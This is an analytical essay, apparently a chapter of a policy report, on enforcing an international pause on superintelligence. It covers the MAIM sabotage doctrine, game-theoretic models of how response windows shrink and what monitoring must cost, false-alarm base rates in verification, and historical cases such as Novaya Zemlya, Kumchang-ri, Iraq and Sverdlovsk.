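A government that couldn't stop its rival by withholding chips might turn to sabotage. Sabotage is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival with superintelligence would either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and dominate every other country, so governments that expect this will disable the project before it succeeds.

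"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a government attacks before its rival finishes the AI project instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack.

A government could climb through several levels of interference:

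- Spies find out what the rival is building.
- Hackers or insiders secretly damage training runs, perhaps so subtly that the developers blame their own mistakes.
- Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power stations that supply them.
- Missiles, drones or saboteurs destroy the buildings.
- The attacker threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) recommends ways to make the standoff more stable. Governments should agree on the order in which they would escalate, so that a cyberattack doesn't look like the start of a general war, and discuss which AI projects they would consider intolerable. They should also avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a race. Over time, inspections and other verification could supplement spying and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja see this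 as a practical route to an enforceable agreement, since neither side would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations.

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, which affects how much of the danger counts as an enforcement hazard. If governments would sabotage superintelligence projects anyway, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, most of the risk comes from the race itself, and only the additional conflict caused by adopting MAIM as a policy is an enforcement hazard.

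### Would governments know when to attack?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by a MIRI researcher, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. There must be a red line that the rival has to cross to get what it wants, and the defender must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The defender must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival must weigh losses against gains when it decides what to do. The essay mainly criticizes the proposal's red line.

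Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. MIRI objects that this comes very late, and that companies approach it gradually, as each new model can do a little more of the research. A model that is better at programming is also likely to be better at AI research, even if its developers only wanted a coding tool. Developers can also make a model more capable after training ends. A foreign government would therefore struggle to tell when its rival had crossed the line.

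Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, and no rival has tested that threshold. Governments could clarify their limits through talks, and a minor act of sabotage would warn the other side that it had gone too far. But a company can automate a little more of its research each month without outsiders noticing, whereas a nationwide blackout is obvious to everyone.

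AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's AI development is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The government could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be a form of blackmail with its own risk of war.

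Hendrycks and Khoja respond that AI companies' security is poor enough for spies to learn a good deal. They add that governments in an ordinary AI race would be just as uncertain and might also attack by mistake. MAIM didn't create this uncertainty, but a government that has promised to attack if its rival goes too far is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report.

### Would sabotage stop a determined rival?

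AI training depends on large, expensive and fragile sites, so an attacker could probably cause long delays. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. A country could build hardened sites or spread its chips around, but this would take time and money away from AI development.

Critics doubt that delays would be enough. MIRI points out that developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one made before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips of different kinds, under different owners and at different sites, would be harder to destroy with one attack. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI progress on both sides but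 didn't stop it.

Slower progress might not deter a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government values success at 1,000 points, loses 10 points by trying, and faces an 80% chance that a rival's sabotage will make the project fail. The remaining 20% chance of success is worth 200 points, so trying is still worth 190 points more than giving up. Sabotage alone would deter this government only if it worked at least 99% of the time. At 80%, the rival would also have to threaten a punishment that outweighs those 190 points, such as attacks on ports or power grids. MIRI worries about this shift from blocking a project to punishing a country, because punishment is more likely to escalate.

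Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, made a related objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argue that a country that abandons its AI project under threat loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't deter every attempt. Protecting a project against sabotage would slow it down, and the threat might steer developers away from the most dangerous methods. A government that kept going after several warnings would also reveal its intentions. They don't think any government would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a strong response.

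### The danger of striking early

If sabotage becomes harder as a project advances, a government has a reason to attack early, when its evidence is weakest. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the first country to build superintelligence could use it to block an attack. He also doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of relevant sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. With so much at stake and so little reliable information, three RAND researchers feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

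Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to an early or mistaken attack, but think the risk would be greater without agreed warnings and intermediate steps. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to war if it saw no other way to keep up. In September 2025, when the conflict with Iran looked contained, they compared MAIM with America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less encouraging now, because a much larger war began five months later.

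*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, presents conflicting views on how much leaders should fear a rival's breakthrough. Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, wouldn't let a country safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, because the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions and the defender could use decoys and unpredictable movements. If leaders believed this, they would have less reason to strike first. Mueller warns, however, that leaders act on what they believe about AI, and that a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still start a war.

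Mazarr thinks superintelligence will develop through many small and uneven advances, so there may never be a single moment when attacking seems necessary. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse, conceal and harden their data centres to make an attack less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend making America's AI industry more resilient, and state that their strategy is not meant to slow AI.

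Hendrycks and Khoja want data centres to remain vulnerable so that no country can race ahead safely, while the RAND researchers want to protect them so that no country gains by attacking. Protection would probably make a sudden attack less likely, but it would make a banned project harder to stop. A government that wanted to be able to enforce a slowdown would therefore have to accept some of the vulnerability that the researchers want to remove.

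### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime. Amazon said a drone that landed nearby had also damaged a third site, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and meant to identify the role such sites play in American military and intelligence work.

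Amazon divides its cloud regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres meant to keep services running if one group fails. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in its Emirati region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps in the region had outages, Fortune reported. More than six months later, Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs, according to the Hindustan Times. Some customers permanently lost data, according to Tangermann (2026), *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*.

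These attacks support the claim that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair, and they also show that backup sites offer limited protection against an enemy who can hit several at once. But the Emirates are across the Gulf from Iran, within easy range of its drones. Most frontier AI data centres in the United States are thousands of kilometres from hostile territory, so China would need long-range missiles, submarines or saboteurs to reach them. Using a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead would be especially dangerous, because American officers couldn't be sure whether it was carrying one.

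Iran's attacks on data centres are weaker evidence about whether sabotaging AI would start a war, because this war had already begun. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes Iran's strategy as using economic pain to counter its enemies' military strength. Iran was not trying to stop a training run. A peacetime attack on an American data centre might provoke a much stronger reaction, particularly if the armed forces used the site. The American military already runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including some intelligence work with Anthropic's AI model Claude, so an attack meant only to slow AI could look like an attack on the military.

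### How likely is a military crisis?

By late 2026, four years of chip controls had led to mineral bans, factory closures and several rounds of hurried negotiation, but not to a blockade of Taiwan. China's largest military exercises around the island between August 2022 and December 2025 followed political events such as a visit by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, the inauguration of a Taiwanese president and American arms sales. The first exercise came two months before the chip controls began. The controls may have added to the hostility, but there is no good evidence that they caused any of these exercises.

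That record should lower estimates of the danger from controls like today's. It is weaker evidence about a strict worldwide ban, because under those controls China has been able to buy some Nvidia chips legally, smuggle others and build its own industry. A ban that prevented all three would give China more to resent and fewer peaceful ways around it. But if China joined the ban and the United States stopped as well, China would have much less reason to fear falling behind.

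There is hardly any record of sabotage. In a 2025 essay, MIRI asked why governments weren't already threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects, beyond export controls, and left the question for future research. Perhaps leaders don't yet believe that a rival's AI threatens their survival, or they do but think an attack would be too dangerous. Economic retaliation for chip controls is well documented, but a military crisis caused by restrictions on compute is still a projection.

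## How long would each side have to respond if the other cheated?

A treaty could ease the fear that drives governments to strike early, because a government that expects to catch cheating in time can wait. A breakout is an advance that breaks the agreement and aims at a decisive lead, and a government's response window is the time it has to answer a breakout before losing its position. Economist Li Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that this window shrinks during a pause even if both sides keep their promises. A pause that was safe at the start could become unstable within two years, even though neither country's AI had improved.

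Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower, with numbers based on guesses about the United States and China. In the model, both countries pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Without a pause, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field.

### How fast could the follower catch up?

The follower improves its AI through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning what the leader has already discovered. Chinese companies, for instance, train their models on the outputs of American ones. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it must close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

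Let G be the gap in capability when the leader halts, a the progress that the follower's own research makes each month, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The gap at first shrinks by a + δG a month, then more slowly as there is less to copy. After t months it is (G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. Setting this to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

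Suppose the follower is 30 points behind, its own research adds 1 point a month, and diffusion closes 13.4% of the gap each month. The leader can then halt for a year before the follower catches up. The follower gains about 5 points a month at first, which would close the gap in six months if it continued, but diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks. After six months the follower is still 9 points behind, and it needs another six months to close the rest.

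The six-month lead and the year of catching up come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group put the American lead at roughly four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, fits both numbers only if diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured that share. If it is about right, the leader could gain time by guarding its secrets, since halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

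### Why the window shrinks during a pause

During the pause, both countries stop trying to make AI more capable, but they keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A country that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more chips to cheat with and closes the same gap sooner.

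| Months into the pause when the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

Suppose inspectors take ten months to discover a secret project. If the project began on the first day of the pause, the leader would still have two months to restart its own research. If it began a year later, the follower would have overtaken the leader about six weeks before anyone found out. A government that watched only the gap in capability would miss this change, because the gap stays the same until somebody cheats.

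Compute may be growing more slowly than Gan assumes, which would give each side longer to respond. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. A treaty that limited chip production would also lengthen the response time, while better algorithms would shorten it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that because algorithms and hardware keep improving, deterrence can slow AI but probably can't halt it permanently. Gan assumes that both countries stop all capability research while they comply, but if academics or small companies kept finding more efficient methods, a cheater could use those too.

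### Would both governments choose to comply?

A long window is useful only if governments will pay to monitor each other. Gan values survival at 1 for each country and strategic control of the world afterwards at another 4. The countries split control equally if they both pause or both race, and a successful cheater takes all of it. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

| What the country does | What its rival does | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
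|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Advances secretly | Keeps pausing | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Races | Races | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Keeps pausing | Advances secretly | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing than by pausing. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival also advances. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause.

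If inspectors catch the cheater in time, its rival restarts AI development and both countries race, so the cheater's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of being caught is just enough to deter cheating, because the cheater's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

This sets a minimum level of monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover an ongoing project. If that rate is m and the window is w months, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the required rate. A 12-month window requires about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months.

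The monitoring rate also has an upper limit, because neither country will accept monitoring whose burden exceeds the benefit of the agreement. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and monitoring at a rate of m discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Each country will therefore accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Above that, it would rather refuse the treaty and race.

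The least monitoring that would deter cheating equals the most that each country would accept when the window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months with unrounded figures. Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on a voluntary agreement no longer works. At month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country with a payoff of only 0.70, less than the 1.0 it could get by racing.

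The agreement can fail even before month 18.9. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will still do better by racing, so monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Most breakouts would still succeed

In Gan's model, 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed at the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating. Deterrence works because the would-be cheater compares its payoffs correctly and decides not to try. A government that wanted control more than Gan assumes, or thought it was unusually good at hiding, might try anyway and would probably succeed.

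Reducing the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. By Gan's formulas, that would cost each country about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, about half of all breakouts would succeed. If MIRI is right that a single reckless project could kill everyone, monitoring at that level would be a poor safeguard.

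### What would make the agreement last longer?

The date depends heavily on what monitoring costs and how quickly the countries can react. Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
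| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower's time to answer a cheating leader also shrinks | 12.4 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would not break down at month 31.8, because after that point the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of almost 14 months, but they have only 12 even on the first day.

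In Gan's example, matched safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe under a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and gives each country more reason to pay for monitoring.

The last two changes in the table concern differences between the countries. A follower that expects to lose a race has less to fear from losing the agreement. It gains less by cooperating and more by cheating successfully. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a similar choice between racing and pausing, also distinguishes between a frontrunner that can pause from a position of strength and a laggard tempted to cut corners. But the leader can cheat too. In Gan's main example, the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, even though the leader's chips are also multiplying.

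The AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, Plan A, includes a five-year pause, so it would need cheaper monitoring or other improvements to last.

### How much would a pause reduce the risk of catastrophe?

Gan also simulates the danger from AI itself. Using a capable model carries some risk each month, and training a stronger one adds more. Safety research, which continues during a pause, reduces both risks. The simulation starts from the AI Futures Project's illustrative guess that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover.

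If both countries race, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month joint pause lowers it to 27%. A leader that paused alone for a year would lower it almost as much, to 29%, but would then have to resume development or be overtaken. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and a 24-month pause lowers the chance to 7%.

These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one completes the takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's project. If the other country continues to the end, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79% rather than 7%, which is still lower than the 99% chance from a race under the same assumption. Most of the increase from 7% to 79% comes from the follower, which Gan assumes learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The 7% figure therefore depends on the winner being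 able to end its rival's project without causing a disaster.

### Would the leader really restart?

The game's payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. Small changes in these values can affect the result. If both countries valued control at 5 instead of 4, cooperation would end at about month 14 under the same formulas.

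A race also has a much lower chance of catastrophe in the game (40%) than in the simulation (80%). When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, the leader's threat to restart is not credible at first, because racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat. No amount of monitoring can deter a follower that knows this. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation then works only until month 10.4.

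The agreement still fails under a lower estimate of the danger. If a full-speed takeoff has a 25% chance of catastrophe, the leader would restart without hesitation, but a pause prevents so little harm that governments won't spend much on monitoring it. Cooperation then fails almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

*The Closing Window* (2026) is more optimistic that leaders would enforce an agreement. It accepts that they might not commit to punishing violations, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish cheating. In Gan's game, the only response to cheating is to resume the race, which is the last thing a worried leader would want to do. Such a leader might turn to sanctions, sabotage or an air strike instead. An agreement that can't rely on the threat of a race may therefore have to rely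 more on the threat of force, which risks war.

### Is the follower really six months behind?

Some recent estimates put China closer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was 93 days behind the best public American models on 3 December, up from 64 days when it was released a month earlier. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with closed models. Neither comparison settles how far apart the countries are, because companies in both may have stronger unreleased models.

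If the real lead is three months and diffusion still supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of about six months. That is below the critical window of 6.89 months, so at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement could not work even on its first day. Halving that cost would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months and make an agreement possible again.

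The follower may also be faster at research than Gan assumes. In Gan's main example, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, which puts it at 13% of the leader's pace. But according to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or roughly a seventh as much. By Gan's rule that four times the compute doubles the pace, China's own research would run at nearly 40% of the American pace. In Gan's closest cases, which keep the six-month lead, cooperation ends after 8.0 months when the follower's pace is 27% of the leader's and after 2.5 months when it is 42%. The comparison is rough because it is based on where chips went, not on how much research they do.

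The main example may be too pessimistic because it treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months of the pause, the leader would still complete the takeoff first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it before then, for example to cripple the leader's data centres.

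### Would faster detection always help?

In Gan's model, faster detection makes cheating less attractive, and its only drawback is its cost. But a modest improvement in detection can be counterproductive in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms deciding when to stop developing a dangerous technology and suggests that the model may also apply to countries. A firm that stops can't start again. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither gains much by stopping first. Sufficiently fast detection ensures that both eventually stop, but it also means that a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. When each firm suspects that the other might never stop, a modest improvement in detection can make an early joint stop harder to achieve, while a larger improvement makes it easier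 again.

Gan also assumes that inspectors' findings are always correct and that both governments see them. Inspectors would sometimes mistake a permitted project for a banned one, and as the window for responding shrank, governments would have less time to check the findings.

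## What happens when an alarm about cheating is false?

A false alarm by inspectors can lead one government to punish or attack another that has kept its promises. Inspectors can also miss a real violation, which lets a secret project continue. If they act on weaker signs to catch more cheaters, they will usually accuse more innocent parties too.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites a year, and one site has a hidden, banned training run. They detect a real violation 90% of the time and wrongly flag an innocent site 1% of the time. They can expect 0.9 true alarms and about ten false ones (1% of 999) a year. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 9.99), or about 8%, even though the inspectors are seldom wrong about any one site.

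Inspectors could raise alarms on weaker evidence. If this raised the detection rate to 99% but the false-positive rate to 5%, they would raise about 50 false alarms a year, and only 2% of their alarms would be real. Or they could require a second test, with the original error rates, before raising an alarm. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, 89% of alarms would be real, but inspectors would catch the violator only 81% of the time. Better equipment can reduce both kinds of error, but with their current equipment, inspectors can reduce one only by increasing the other.

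The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how common cheating is. If ten of the 1,000 sites were guilty instead of one, an alarm from the original inspectors would be right 48% of the time. A government that thinks its rival cheats routinely will believe an alarm that a more trusting government would dismiss, and both may be reasoning correctly from their own assumptions.

### Has anyone measured the error rates?

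The rates above are invented, and real ones for AI verification are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports results for a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample that could draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. The paper cautions that this is a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. It gives no false-alarm rate.

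Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about a hundred H100s. If inspectors checked the larger group with a 1% false-positive rate, they would raise 100 to 300 false alarms a year. If one of those sites were cheating, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. The MIRI draft would monitor clusters much smaller than these.

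Finding a data centre also doesn't show what its owner is doing with it. Epoch AI, which maps American data centres from public sources, acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave it "in the dark about who uses it", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Inspectors who got inside still couldn't check for danger directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes looking for large training runs instead, because nobody understands AI well enough to define a dangerous system. The rules could therefore prohibit a harmless run and allow a dangerous one.

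Combining several kinds of evidence should help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras, suppliers' records, checks of building designs and public information, and inspections of suspect sites. But as with the second test in the example, combining sources helps less if they tend to be wrong in the same cases.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with bans on research, some of them not ready to use. One is the polygraph, which scientists have not shown to screen people reliably. Scher thinks even weak signals could be useful as a prompt for further investigation. That seems right as long as governments treat them only as a prompt.

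An accused government also could not easily prove its innocence. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about one million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips are unaccounted for. No country could prove that none of those chips were in a hidden building on its territory.

### How much evidence would a government need before it attacked?

A government that receives an alarm has to decide what to do before it knows the truth. Let c be the cost of attacking the suspected site, L the loss if a real breakout goes unanswered, and p the probability that the suspect is guilty. Attacking costs c whether or not the suspect is guilty. Doing nothing costs L if the suspect is guilty, so the expected loss is pL. Attacking is the better choice when pL is greater than c, or in other words when

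p > c/L

The more a government fears superintelligence, the larger L is and the less evidence the government needs. The table below applies this to the strike discussed earlier, which might start a nuclear war and has an expected death toll of 100 million. It counts only the eight billion people alive today and assumes that the strike would certainly stop the project.

| Chance that the breakout would kill everyone | Expected deaths if it is real and nobody stops it | Probability of guilt needed to justify a strike |
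|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 1.4% |
| 50% | 4 billion | 2.5% |
| 10% | 800 million | 12.5% |
| 1% | 80 million | No probability is high enough |

If an alarm had an 8% chance of being real, the first two governments would attack and the other two would hold back. If the first two acted on every such alarm, they would bomb about eleven innocent sites for each guilty one.

Weak countries would have the most to fear from false alarms, because the threshold for attacking is much lower when the target can't retaliate. If a strike would kill 100,000 people, even a government that put the chance of extinction at 1% would attack if it saw a one-in-800 chance that the target was cheating.

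This rule is crude. If a strike had only a 50% chance of stopping the project, the government would need twice as much evidence. The rule also leaves out the damage to the agreement. A country that was wrongly bombed has good reason to leave, and its neighbours have reason to stop admitting inspectors.

Usually a government can also investigate before it decides. Suppose an investigation always finds the truth, but a real breakout has a probability q of succeeding before the investigators finish. If the suspect is guilty, waiting costs L with probability q, and otherwise c, because the government attacks once it is sure. An immediate attack is then better only when

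p > c/(qL + (1 − q)c)

If the government in the second row of the table has a 1% chance of running out of time (q), it should attack at once only if it is at least 72% sure that the alarm is true. That threshold falls to 20% when q is 10%, and to 5% when q is 50%. If the government is only 8% sure, it should investigate as long as q is below about 28%. Gan expects response windows to shrink during a pause. If they do, q will rise, and an alarm that once led to an investigation could lead to an attack.

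By the same arithmetic, first steps such as asking for an inspection make sense even on slight evidence, because they do very little harm compared with an unanswered breakout.

### Three false alarms and a real violation

On 16 August 1997, seismometers picked up a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. The year before, Russia had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests. CIA analysts first told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL. Russia denied this and demanded an apology.

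Satellite images added little to the accusation, because permitted work would have looked the same. They showed technicians at the test site lowering equipment, plugging test holes and stringing cables, as they would before a nuclear test. But Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, argues that the technicians were probably preparing experiments that the treaty allows, in which chemical explosives blow apart nuclear material without starting a chain reaction.

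According to Richards and Kim's *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), automatic systems located the tremor within about an hour, under the sea and about 100 kilometres from the test site. Five days after the event, Norway's leading expert faxed the Pentagon an analysis showing that the waves looked like those of an earthquake. A week later, *The Washington Times* reported that Russia was suspected of nuclear testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the CIA did not clear Russia until 4 November, and its panel of experts still would not say whether the tremor was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

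Richards and Kim note that governments may have to decide quickly about such events, although the best data arrive days or weeks later. But in this case good data arrived early. Sykes blames officials more than instruments, because once they had passed the accusation to their superiors, the superiors found it hard to withdraw. Officials had also treated four of the five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 as suspicious or ambiguous, but detailed study showed that all five were natural.

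The suspicion that North Korea had a nuclear site at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Geumchang-ri) took longer to resolve. Satellite photographs had shown tunnels and pipelines there, and the military crew that built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was working at the site. Some analysts thought it could hold a reactor, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The tunnels alone were weak evidence. Quinones pointed out in *North Korea’s Underground Construction* that North Korea builds underground for many purposes, and he urged the United States to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

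North Korea at first demanded $300 million for access. After four rounds of talks, it let in fourteen American experts in May 1999, and it received 600,000 tons of food aid. The experts measured and filmed the tunnels for two days. They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the State Department's statement (Rubin (1999), in *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US government's report concluded that the site was unsuitable for a Yongbyon-type plutonium reactor. A second visit in 2000 confirmed the findings.

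The inspection worked because North Korea had something to gain from allowing it and the United States could wait months for it. But it covered only one site. American intelligence agencies later concluded that North Korea had begun to seek uranium enrichment equipment at around the same time, which inspecting the tunnels could not have revealed.

Inspections did not prevent a war in Iraq. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes that judgement as resting almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes so well before that analysts expected to find little direct evidence, so its absence did not reassure them. A clean inspection can't change a government's mind if the government expects one whether or not the other side is cheating. UN inspectors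 returned in November 2002 and visited several hundred sites. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and investigators afterwards found no active weapons programmes.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme is the strongest warning against ignoring doubtful alarms. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no routine inspections, then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran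 one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, traced the deaths to the laboratory by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of it.

A government that dismissed every ambiguous sign of cheating would have been right about Novaya Zemlya but badly wrong about Sverdlovsk. Supporters of an AI ban fear missing real cheating more than raising a false alarm, because they don't expect humanity to survive a secret superintelligence project long enough for a defector to expose it.

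### How two governments that comply can come to suspect each other

Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, although it had little left to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. American analysts saw his secrecy as further evidence of weapons.

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains how steps one country takes to protect itself often make other countries less safe. Those countries respond, and all can end up worse off though none wanted a conflict. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attacking was easier than defending and nobody could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. An AI agreement could meet both conditions if governments believe the first to build superintelligence will win and if permitted and banned work use the same chips.

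Suppose China bars foreign inspectors from a data centre that its navy uses to track submarines. American analysts can't rule out a banned training run there, so as a precaution the United States moves some of its chips into better-protected buildings and keeps a team of researchers ready to restart development. To Chinese analysts, the United States now appears to be hiding chips and assembling researchers, so China restricts inspections further and prepares a team of its own. If each government concludes that ten sites in 1,000 are probably breaking the ban, instead of one, it will judge the next alarm 48% likely to be real instead of 8%, even though neither country has cheated.

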